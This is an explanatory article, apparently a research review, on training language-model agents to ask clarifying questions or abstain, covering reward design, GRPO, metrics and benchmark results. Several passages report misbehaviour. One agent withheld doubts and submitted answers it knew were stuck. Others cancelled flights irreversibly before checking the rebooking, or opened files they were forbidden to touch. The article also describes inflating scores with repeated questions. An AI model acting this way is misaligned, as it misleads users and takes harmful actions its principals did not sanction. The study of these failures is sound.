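# Training language-model agents to ask clarifying questions and abstain

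## Asking, abstaining and guessing, and how a model is trained to do each

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or booking travel. Users give it instructions in ordinary language, and they leave things out. An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information the agent needs to do what the user wants, or when it has more than one reasonable reading. In the second case it is also ambiguous. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and the traveller's patience with layovers. A more capable model would still lack these facts, because only the user knows them.

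The mistake can stay hidden for a long time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters (quarters of the company's accounting year) rather than calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

### What an agent can do about a gap

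The agent can ask the user a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer could change what the agent does next. "Shall I begin?" does not count. Answering a clarifying question takes some of the user's time and attention, and the agent usually has to wait for the reply.

The agent can also look for the missing fact itself. If a file in the same folder shows which currency the company reports in, the agent has no reason to interrupt anyone. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that write long research reports from web searches, and they argue that such agents should separate uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test around the second kind of information. The agent receives a brief and a set of records, but some facts that the decision depends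 on appear only in the day's notes, which an operator holds. In the quarterly report, the company's files may well show when its fiscal year starts, but they will not show which quarters this user has in mind. Gulati and colleagues point out, however, that an agent that asks very early may ask about something it would have come across anyway.

Guessing means proceeding on an assumption that the user has not confirmed, whether or not the agent states it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. In the paper's example of the harm an unstated assumption can do, a traveller who relies on public transport books accommodation from the agent's travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumed a car.

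Stating an assumption lets the user catch a wrong guess, but it doesn't make the guess more likely to be right. Wen and colleagues compared research reports that stated an assumption with reports that showed no awareness of a gap, and the reports that stated an assumption lost more quality in three of four conditions. Those reports may have dealt with harder cases, because agents probably notice large gaps more easily than small ones, as the researchers suggest. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions lowers quality.

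Sometimes an agent can avoid the choice by covering every reading. Song and colleagues observed how models responded to a question about automatically limiting a child's tablet use. One model asked which device the child had, and another gave instructions for several devices. Covering every reading works for advice but works badly for booking a flight.

### Where asking ends and abstaining begins

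An agent abstains when it openly declines to answer or stops the task instead of guessing. When it asks a clarifying question, it expects a reply and intends to continue the task, whereas abstaining ends the task or hands it back to the user.

Asking and abstaining overlap in a message such as "I have not built the table, because the request does not say which quarters you want." The agent declines, but it also names what is missing, so the user can reply "fiscal" as if answering a question. Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusing to answer, but allows for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a tentative answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), counts any response that refrains from a definitive answer, including a request for clarification.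 In one of its examples, a dog owner gives a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Both "I don't know" and "How much does she weigh?" would count as abstaining, though only the second requests the information needed to calculate the dose.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents with tools, counts either an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstention. It does not count stopping silently, or taking the critical action while voicing doubts about it. A high abstention score may therefore include many requests for clarification, but readers can infer little from it about the ask rate (the share of underspecified cases in which a model asks at least one clarifying question) unless refusals and clarification requests are counted separately.

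An agent with tools must also abstain before its actions cause harm. Liu and colleagues describe an instruction to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before finding that the next one had no suitable seat. They honestly reported that the rebooking had failed, but by then the traveller had neither flight.

### When a question is worth its cost

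Suppose a user asks for a table of quarterly sales. "Quarterly" could refer to calendar or fiscal quarters, and 70% of users who make this request mean calendar quarters. The right table is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Having to answer a question first lowers that value by a small amount c, say 0.05.

- Guess the likelier reading: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- Ask, then build what the user wants: 1 − c = 0.95
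- Asking beats guessing when 1 − c > 0.7, that is, when c < 0.3

This assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent acts on it correctly. Dong and colleagues state the same rule more generally, saying that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result exceeds the penalty for asking. If 97% of users meant calendar quarters, a question could gain at most 0.03, which is less than a penalty of 0.05, so the agent should build the table without asking.

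The rule also assumes that the first table is final. If the user can check it quickly and easily reply "fiscal, please", acting first can be as good as asking or better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) works out this case in detail. Abstaining scores 0 on this scale, the same as a wrong table, so it can never beat a guess. It can be the better choice only when a wrong result is worse than no result, and how much worse it must be depends on the agent's chance of being right.

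The idea of pricing questions this way is older than language-model agents. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked clarifying questions for posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by their expected value:

EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a), summed over the possible answers a

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Here p is the post, q a candidate question, P the probability of getting answer a, and U a score for how complete the post becomes with that answer in it. In the paper's example, someone asks for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. It is useful to ask which version they run, but not what make of wifi card they have. A question that names one exact kernel release is likely to get a "no", which adds little information. Neural networks trained on 77,097 triples of post, question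 and answer estimated P and U. For the evaluation, pairs of experts picked the best of ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. The experts seldom chose the same one (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.15), but one expert's favourite was usually among the questions that the other accepted (0.87), so there is often more than one good question to ask.

Datasets of ambiguous questions followed in 2020. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and found that over half the questions were ambiguous. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 at its London premiere and on 16 November in cinemas. Systems had to list all the answers, with the question reworded to fit each one, so that they didn't need to ask the user for clarification. Aliannejadi,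 Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, described ClariQ, a competition in which systems rated from 1 to 4 how much a request needed clarification, then picked the most suitable clarifying question from a bank. The training data held 3,304 questions and 11,489 question-answer pairs. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplied a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, as an alternative to answering every interpretation.

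### The stages of training

A typical language model's training determines whether it asks, abstains or guesses, rather than a programmed rule like c < 0.3. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, they then typically apply supervised fine-tuning, followed by optimisation on human feedback and then with rewards that a program can verify.

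In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects instructions with example responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given everything before it. If every instruction gets an immediate answer, even the vague ones, the model learns to answer vague instructions immediately. To teach it to ask questions this way, someone has to write or generate examples in which the right response is a question.

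Preference optimisation needs a judgement about which of two responses is better, rather than an example of an ideal response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the language model as the reference point. With either method, a model learns to ask about the quarterly table only if judges prefer the question to a finished table, even though the finished table looks more helpful.

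In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program, rather than a judge, scores the model's own attempts at a task, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the tests that a piece of code must pass. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or task result is right. A developer can add a question reward, which the model earns for the clarifying question itself. A simulated user, which is another language model that has been given the hidden intent, usually answers the questions the model asks during an attempt, because training involves many thousands of attempts and a person couldn't reply in all of them.

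### One step of GRPO

A common method for this last stage is Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a version of it to teach clarification. For each prompt the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i. The method then computes an advantage for each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

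Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in attempts with a negative advantage, while limiting how much one step can change the model.

Suppose a model attempts the quarterly table five times, which is the group size that Li and colleagues use. In four attempts, it guesses calendar quarters. In the other, it asks, takes a 0.05 penalty for the question and builds the right table.

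| What the user meant | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal quarters | Each of the four guesses | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fiscal quarters | The one that asks | 0.95 | +2.0 |
| Calendar quarters | Each of the four guesses | 1 | +0.5 |
| Calendar quarters | The one that asks | 0.95 | −2.0 |

For the user who meant fiscal quarters, the step strongly reinforces asking. For the user who meant calendar quarters, it discourages asking just as strongly. Every attempt succeeded for that user, so the rewards differ only by the penalty for asking, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.02 magnifies that difference. Since 70% of users mean calendar quarters, the asking attempt averages 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8, although asking has an average reward of 0.95 and guessing only 0.70. Without the division, it would average about +0.2. Removing the penalty instead would give every attempt in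 the calendar group the same reward, and asking would again be reinforced on average.

This depends on all the guesses being alike. If one of the four guesses uses fiscal quarters instead, the asking attempt has a positive advantage with both kinds of user, about +1.2 and +0.4. So whether a small penalty per question can train the model to stop asking depends on the other attempts in the group.

Now suppose that none of the five attempts asks a question. If all five guess calendar quarters, they all earn 0 or all earn 1. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't push the model in any direction. If some guess fiscal quarters and are right, GRPO reinforces that guess. Asking isn't reinforced in either case, because GRPO reinforces only text that the model has produced. The probability of asking can still drift as the probabilities of other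 responses change, but nothing steers it towards good questions. A model that asks in 1% of its attempts will produce a group of five with no questions about 95% of the time.

Even with a reward for questions, training can favour asking only if at least one attempt in the group contains a question. Li and colleagues reward informative questions, but they note that this reward gives no signal when an attempt contains no question, so they also penalise failing to ask about an ambiguous request. But if none of the five attempts contains a question, all receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

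Their own results look like a counterexample but probably aren't one. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a model on example conversations with clarifying questions, but it never asked one on a test of 1,952 questions about financial tables. After reinforcement learning, it asked in 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning had left a small probability of asking, too small to show up in the test but large enough for clarifying questions to appear occasionally among the many attempts sampled in training.

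## Measuring whether a model asks at the right moment

A model can guess when it should have asked, and it can ask when it already had the information it needed. A measure that counts only one of these mistakes favours a model that always makes the other.

### Ask rate, false-ask rate and selectivity

The simplest test gives a model both underspecified and fully specified requests and counts how often it asks about each kind:

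- Ask rate = underspecified cases in which the model asks at least one clarifying question / all underspecified cases
- False-ask rate = fully specified cases in which the model asks anyway / all fully specified cases
- Selectivity = ask rate − false-ask rate

After reinforcement learning, Li, Wu and Meng's model asked in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Its selectivity, the difference between these rates, is 61 percentage points. Selectivity is 0 for a model that always asks, never asks or asks at random, even though always asking gives a perfect ask rate of 100% and never asking gives a perfect false-ask rate of 0%.

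Selectivity doesn't show how many needless questions a user will see, because that also depends on how many requests are underspecified. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests are underspecified. A model that asks about 87% of those and 26% of the rest would ask 87 useful questions and 234 needless ones. A model that asks about 61% of the underspecified requests and none of the rest would have the same selectivity, but it would ask 61 useful questions and no needless ones.

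*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports how accurately agents judge whether a request is underspecified. An accuracy figure means little without the share of underspecified requests in the test, because an agent that always asks would score 50% if half the requests were underspecified and 80% if four-fifths were.

Researchers also differ in what they count as asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts every attempt in which the agent uses a tool for asking the user. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts explicit requests for information or permission, but not an agent's checks of its own work. Both measures group an agent that states its assumption with one that never noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues separate these cases by recording whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising a gap.

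### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

A long task can have several gaps. An agent that asks about one of them and guesses the rest still counts as having asked. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore score every question and every gap:

- Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

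Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks fifty questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give 44%.

| Agent, on a task with five gaps | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
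|---|---|---|---|
| Asks fifty questions, resolves four gaps | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks one question, resolves one gap | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Asks five questions, resolves four gaps | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent that asks one question scores more than twice as high as the one that asks fifty, although it leaves four gaps open. Whether it should rank higher depends on how much a question burdens the user and how much harm an open gap does, and the formula includes neither.

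If each relevant question resolves a different gap, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2R / (n + k), where R is the number of gaps resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score whenever its chance of resolving a new gap is greater than half the current score. The fifty-question agent should ask again if it has an 8% chance of resolving a new gap, but the agent with a score of 80% should ask only if its chance is above 40%. The decision therefore depends on how well the agent has done so far, rather than on the penalty for asking a question, as it did under the rule in the previous section.

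An agent can also inflate its score by repeating questions, because precision counts a question as relevant even if the user has already answered it. If the fifty-question agent replaced its 46 irrelevant questions with rewordings of an answered one, its Ask-F1 would rise from 14.5% to 89%. (Trinh and colleagues do penalise repeats when they use questions as a training signal.) Conversely, an agent that puts three questions into one message can score too low, because the scoring program matches each message to at most one gap. The user might well prefer that message to three separate interruptions.

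Every task in their benchmark is missing information, so the benchmark can't measure the false-ask rate, which is how often an agent asks questions about complete requests. Precision reflects irrelevant questions, but only on tasks where the agent has something to ask.

### Precision and recall for abstention

The matching measures for abstention need a set of questions in which some call for an answer and others call for abstaining:

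- Abstention recall = questions on which the model rightly abstains / all questions that call for abstaining
- Abstention precision = questions on which the model rightly abstains / all questions on which it abstains

Kirichenko and colleagues measure precision, recall and their harmonic mean (F1), but concentrate on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. Recall is misleading without a check on precision. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) describes a question-answering system tested on 130 questions, 35 of which had no answer in the available documents. The system abstained on 34 of the 35, a recall of 97%. But it also abstained on 93 of the 95 questions that did have an answer, so its precision was 34/127, or 27%. Its F1 was 42.0%, slightly below the 42.4% that a program would have scored by abstaining on every question.

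The paper gives a much higher "precision measure" of 94% because it calculates it from the 35 unanswerable questions alone. It reports accuracy on the answerable questions separately, and the system got one of them right.

A language model usually judges whether a response counts as abstaining, and its verdict on borderline cases depends on its instructions. The instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention. "Assuming you mean calendar quarters, here is the table" could therefore count as abstaining under those instructions, while Wen and colleagues would class it as a stated assumption. The judge can also be wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it erred equally often on responses that abstained and responses that didn't, a model that never abstained would be recorded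 as abstaining 12% of the time.

### Task success and lucky guesses

Checking only whether the task came out right gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-chosen question. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents first-person video and had them shop or save videos and places on simulated websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs on these tasks. The researchers read all 78 and found that in 69, at least two plausible readings still called for different choices when the agent made its selection. The agent had asked a question and received an answer before choosing in only three.

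The result also depends on what the checker measures. In AM-BENCH, Huang and colleagues check whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it respected the user's constraints, including any left out of the altered request. Agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs with the constraints missing and 77.0% with complete instructions. None of those runs with missing constraints respected all the constraints, a failure that checking completion alone would have missed.

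Success rates can also be unfair to agents that ask questions. No one answers the agents' questions in AM-BENCH, so an agent that stops and waits for a reply usually fails. To estimate how much answers could have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. For requests that left out the goal, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that asking restores all the missing information. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original tasks in one of Pu and colleagues' task sets, but on the underspecified versions it solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask a simulated user.

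### When is a question needed?

Suppose the request for a quarterly table doesn't name a currency, but a file in the same folder does. If annotators labelled the request from its wording alone, the ask rate wrongly penalizes an agent that finds the file instead of asking. Trinh and colleagues avoid this by accepting a gap only if the answer isn't in anything the agent can access and the agent couldn't realistically guess it. A question about the currency would then count as irrelevant and lower the agent's precision. This seems right if the file is easy to find, but less so if the search takes an hour and the user could have answered in seconds.

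Pu and colleagues test whether a missing detail matters by removing it from a task and having agents attempt the task several times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed and the end results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway. Of their 285 altered tasks, 70 have a benign gap. Questions on those tasks raise the overall ask rate, although it would make more sense to count them towards a false-ask rate. The labels also depend on which agents are used in the trials. A stronger agent might find a fact that the others missed, and several agents might succeed only because they share a default assumption that happens to be right.

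Some requests have two readings that lead to the same result. For example, if a company's fiscal year starts in January, its fiscal quarters are the calendar quarters, so an agent that knows this has no reason to ask which is meant. Labeling requests by their wording would still count this as a missed question. Chen and colleagues handle this better by treating a request as settled when one item satisfies every plausible reading.

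In CLEAT, Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could. They measure the difference by running the agent repeatedly from the same point in a task, with the same hidden goal:

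value of a question = average result after asking it − average result after letting the agent proceed

The airline question has a value of zero, or less if the test penalizes questions. A useful question also scores zero if the agent ignores the answer, so the measure reflects the agent's skill as well as how useful the question is. The measure requires many runs and a known goal, so it is practical in a laboratory but not with real users.

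Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. Someone reporting a software bug can copy the error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of a cache. The ask rate counts questions about both. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, shorten bug reports and call a question answerable if the answer appears only in the original report, unanswerable if it appears in neither version, and redundant if the shortened report already contains it. They acknowledge that the original report is only a rough guide to what a user knows. Ask-F1 counts a sensible question as irrelevant if nobody wrote down the answer. That seems too harsh when the agent had good reason to think the user might know. Even "I don't know" is useful, because it signals that the agent should choose a default or abstain, but the question still took up the user's time.

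Other gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. It may have to open a database to discover that any of seven columns could hold the "overall" rating the user mentioned. A test that scores only the first reply would count the agent as guessing, even though it had no reason to ask yet. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting databases, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%.

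Ask-F1 counts questions from the whole run, so it allows for late discoveries. But it also gives an agent that cancels a flight before asking about the replacement the same credit as one that asks first. Gulati and colleagues note that benchmarks of long tasks don't vary the point at which clarification arrives, so they can't be used to measure how much a delay hurts performance. Chen and colleagues do record whether an agent asked before it first selected an item.

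### User time and disputed labels

None of these measures includes the user's time. Pu and colleagues say that asking interrupts the user, delays the work and reduces trust, but they don't measure these effects. Instead, they divide the improvement in task success by the number of questions. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of attempts and gained 0.24 percentage points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked in 87% and gained 0.04. GPT-5.2 still gained more overall, 6.5 points against 4.8. A model can raise its gain per question by asking only when the answer is almost sure to help and guessing the rest of the time.

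Counting questions also treats them all as equally demanding, although "Calendar or fiscal?" takes a second to answer and "What is the table for, and who will read it?" may take several minutes. EgoUseBench doesn't score the wording, since any first question on an ambiguous task gets the same prepared reply.

Most of the measures also require someone to judge which requests are underspecified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, for example, used expert ratings of bug reports on a scale from 0 (well specified) to 3, and chose to treat the 112 reports rated 2 or 3 as highly underspecified.

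Deleting a detail from a request doesn't always create a need to ask about it either. If someone removes the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34", the result is "find all users", a complete request for something else, and an agent has no reason to ask about ages. Pu and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and discarded 18 of 233 candidates for one task set.

Labelling errors limit the score a perfect model can reach. If annotators mislabel 10% of the cases in each group, a model that asks exactly when it should will have an ask rate of 90%, a false-ask rate of 10% and so a selectivity of 80 points. A model that scores higher has learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

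## How often agents ask when instructions are incomplete

Agents given an incomplete instruction usually proceed without asking for clarification, but how often they ask varies widely. In tests that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, the same DeepSeek model asked in 3% of runs under one agent program and in 47% under another. An ask rate therefore describes a particular combination of model, kind of task and agent program.

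### Planted gaps in database and coding tasks

HIL-BENCH, which Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 tasks with 1,131 deliberate gaps in their instructions. Half the tasks require a database query, and half require a change to a large, real codebase. Annotators took tasks that leading models could solve about 85% of the time within three attempts, then removed or obscured three to five facts in each. In 42% of the gaps, a needed value is missing. For example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what time counts as quick. Another 36% have several reasonable readings, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

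The agent can question a simulated user through a tool. A Llama 3.3 model checks whether each question targets one of the planted gaps. If it does, the agent gets a prepared answer, and otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, so an agent can't do well by guessing. At least one model also had to come close to 90% when it had all the answers.

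The table gives the results as of April 2026. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column is the estimated number of questions per task, which is the average number of gaps (3.8) multiplied by the share of gaps resolved and divided by the share of questions that were relevant. Repeated questions would make the true number higher.

| Model and task type | Passes with full information | Passes when it must decide to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions | Questions per task |
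|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
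| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 5.0 |

The large fall in pass rates makes asking look rarer than it was. An agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it, so it can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. For example, an agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, will resolve all four gaps in a task in 14% of attempts. It will do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual pass rate on database tasks.

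The estimates in the last column also separate two problems that the pass rates hide. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, where nearly four were needed. Opus 4.6 asked about five per coding task, which would have been enough, but roughly three in four of them missed the planted gaps. (Some of those may have been sensible questions that no annotator had prepared an answer for.)

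Every model resolved less than half of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about general engineering practice that they can fill almost any gap with a plausible default. Database queries more often depend on an organisation's own terms, such as what "overcrowded" means at a particular school, and an agent can more easily detect that such a definition is missing.

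Most of the gaps also become visible only once the agent has started, as indicated by how sharply Opus 4.6's results dropped without its database tools. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since the conflicting statements are often side by side in the description. The researchers tested only one model, and only on database tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about coding. Still, it suggests that telling the agent to ask all its questions at the start would not help much here.

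### Different models, different failures

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. On database tasks, 73–93% of their tool-use failures came from calling the right tool with the wrong values. Giving them a way to ask questions changed this very little, because they seldom detected that information was missing.

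Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem more often. In 45% of its failures in the category that the researchers call alignment, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It was also the only model that the researchers saw state that a task was infeasible. An agent that recognizes it is stuck could ask or abstain. Submitting an answer without a warning is arguably worse than guessing without noticing, because the agent withholds a doubt that the user would want to know about.

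Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when it could ask clarifying questions. On database tasks, the share of its tool failures that came from leaving work incomplete fell by 38 percentage points, but the share that came from inaccurate actions rose by 44 points. On coding tasks, the improvement disappeared.

These differences matter for training because a model that doesn't notice gaps has to learn to detect them, while Opus 4.6 often needed to act on a gap it had already written down. A single reward for asking might treat both models alike. The descriptions of the model families are less certain than the pass rates, because a language model classified the attempts and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what led to an action.

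### What happens when agents are told to ask

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 bug reports and feature requests, or "issues", from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human annotators had judged the issues complete, and GPT-4o wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each. The agents worked in one of three conditions: with the complete issue, with the vague version and no one to ask, or with the vague version and a simulated user who had read the complete issue.

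The models didn't ask questions unless they were explicitly prompted to interact. The researchers therefore required interaction in their main experiment, which raised the share of issues solved by up to 74% in relative terms compared with working alone. Because the agents had to ask, this figure measures how useful the answers were, not how willing agents are to ask.

Answers made up much of the lost ground. With a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. (Pu and colleagues found a similar partial recovery with Claude Opus 4.5 in LHAW.)

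Part of the gain in AMBIG-SWE came from help that many real users couldn't give. The simulated user could tell the agent which files needed changing, but people reporting bugs often don't know this, and an agent can usually find it out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations in 9% of cases and solved 60% of those issues, compared with 38% of the rest. The two sets of issues may have differed in other ways, so the locations may not explain the whole difference. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations. It often searched the code and found the same files again.

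A separate test measured whether models could tell the complete issues from the vague ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were notably accurate, at 89% and 84%. Changing the prompt gave limited improvement, and the effect varied by model. A prompt can make an agent ask more without making it much better at choosing when to ask. The two high scores may overstate the models' ability, because the rewriting removed code snippets and error messages, which naturally incomplete issues tend to keep. A model could therefore have recognised some vague versions by their appearance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

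King and Flanigan (2026) built a more conversational test, *Dialogue-SWEBench*, from the same 500 issues. The agent starts with a brief opening request and has to get the rest from a simulated user. This user has a name and a persona, knows the original issue and can't run code. Every agent has the same tools, including one for messaging the user, but the agents differ in their program, meaning the instructions and workflow around the model.

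With OpenHands, a widely used program for coding agents, four models solved an average of 32.9% of the issues. A version of OpenHands designed to resolve ambiguity with the user raised that to 44.1%. King and Flanigan's agent, which keeps a list of the details it needs and marks the ones it doesn't yet know as "unknown", reached 46.9%. It cost $0.38 per issue, compared with $0.48 for plain OpenHands, because it took fewer steps.

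GPT-5-mini improved the most. With the new agent, it solved 58.8% of issues, up from 34.3%, and its average number of exchanges with the user rose from 2.1 to 8.4. The larger GPT-5 already averaged 12.2 exchanges under plain OpenHands but solved only 47.5% of issues. With the new agent, it had slightly fewer exchanges and solved 58.0%. King and Flanigan traced some of GPT-5's failures to needless questions and others to a missing detail that it never followed up. In general, agents that sent more messages seeking information solved more issues. But a message can also report progress or offer further help, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how often an agent asks questions.

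These results strongly suggest that the models could ask useful questions long before they did so by default. Different instructions and a place to track missing information were enough to bring about the change, without new training. But the results don't show that prompting solves the problem, because every vague request in both benchmarks lacked something important, so an agent that always asked would have done well. Neither the 74% nor the 46.9% reflects the inconvenience of unnecessary questions to users whose requests were already complete.

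### Which gaps lead to a question

AM-BENCH, published in October 2026, tests the newest models in this group of benchmarks: GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint on what the agent was allowed to do was either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each pairing of the five models and four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

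The ask rates, averaged over models and programs, depended heavily on what was unclear:

| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraint | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Across all six versions, agents asked about 14% of the time on average. The highest rate, for tasks with a missing goal, was still less than a third, which may be the most surprising result because the need to ask is so clear. In one of these tasks, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The altered request names the file and lists some things the agent must not do, but leaves out what to do with the file.

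Agents that didn't ask for missing information didn't always guess instead. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 running in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. In 141 runs with a missing goal, it left the task unfinished without breaking a rule 112 times. It asked for information in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57. An unfinished task therefore doesn't show that the agent asked, or that it abstained, since abstaining requires it to decline openly.

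The low ask rates for constraints should be read differently, because a constraint can be removed without leaving anything in the request that would lead a careful person to ask. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the files breaks a rule it had no way of knowing about, and the new wording practically invites it to do so. Huang and colleagues count this as a violation, which makes sense as a measure of the damage an unstated rule can do but is much less convincing as a measure of missed questions. The ask rate of 5.8% for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because the agent had at least a partial warning.

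Even a valuable question does little good if agents rarely ask it when it would help. Based on each agent's results on the complete tasks, the researchers estimated that agents asked questions in 37% of the recoverable failures when the goal was missing, but in only 4% when a constraint was missing. Better answers from users would not help with the remaining failures, because the agents asked no questions in them.

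### The influence of the agent program

The agent program decides what the model sees, which tools it has and what happens when it stops to wait. Huang and colleagues' grid makes it possible to compare its influence with the model's. These are the average ask rates over the six unclear versions, again as of October 2026:

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
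| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
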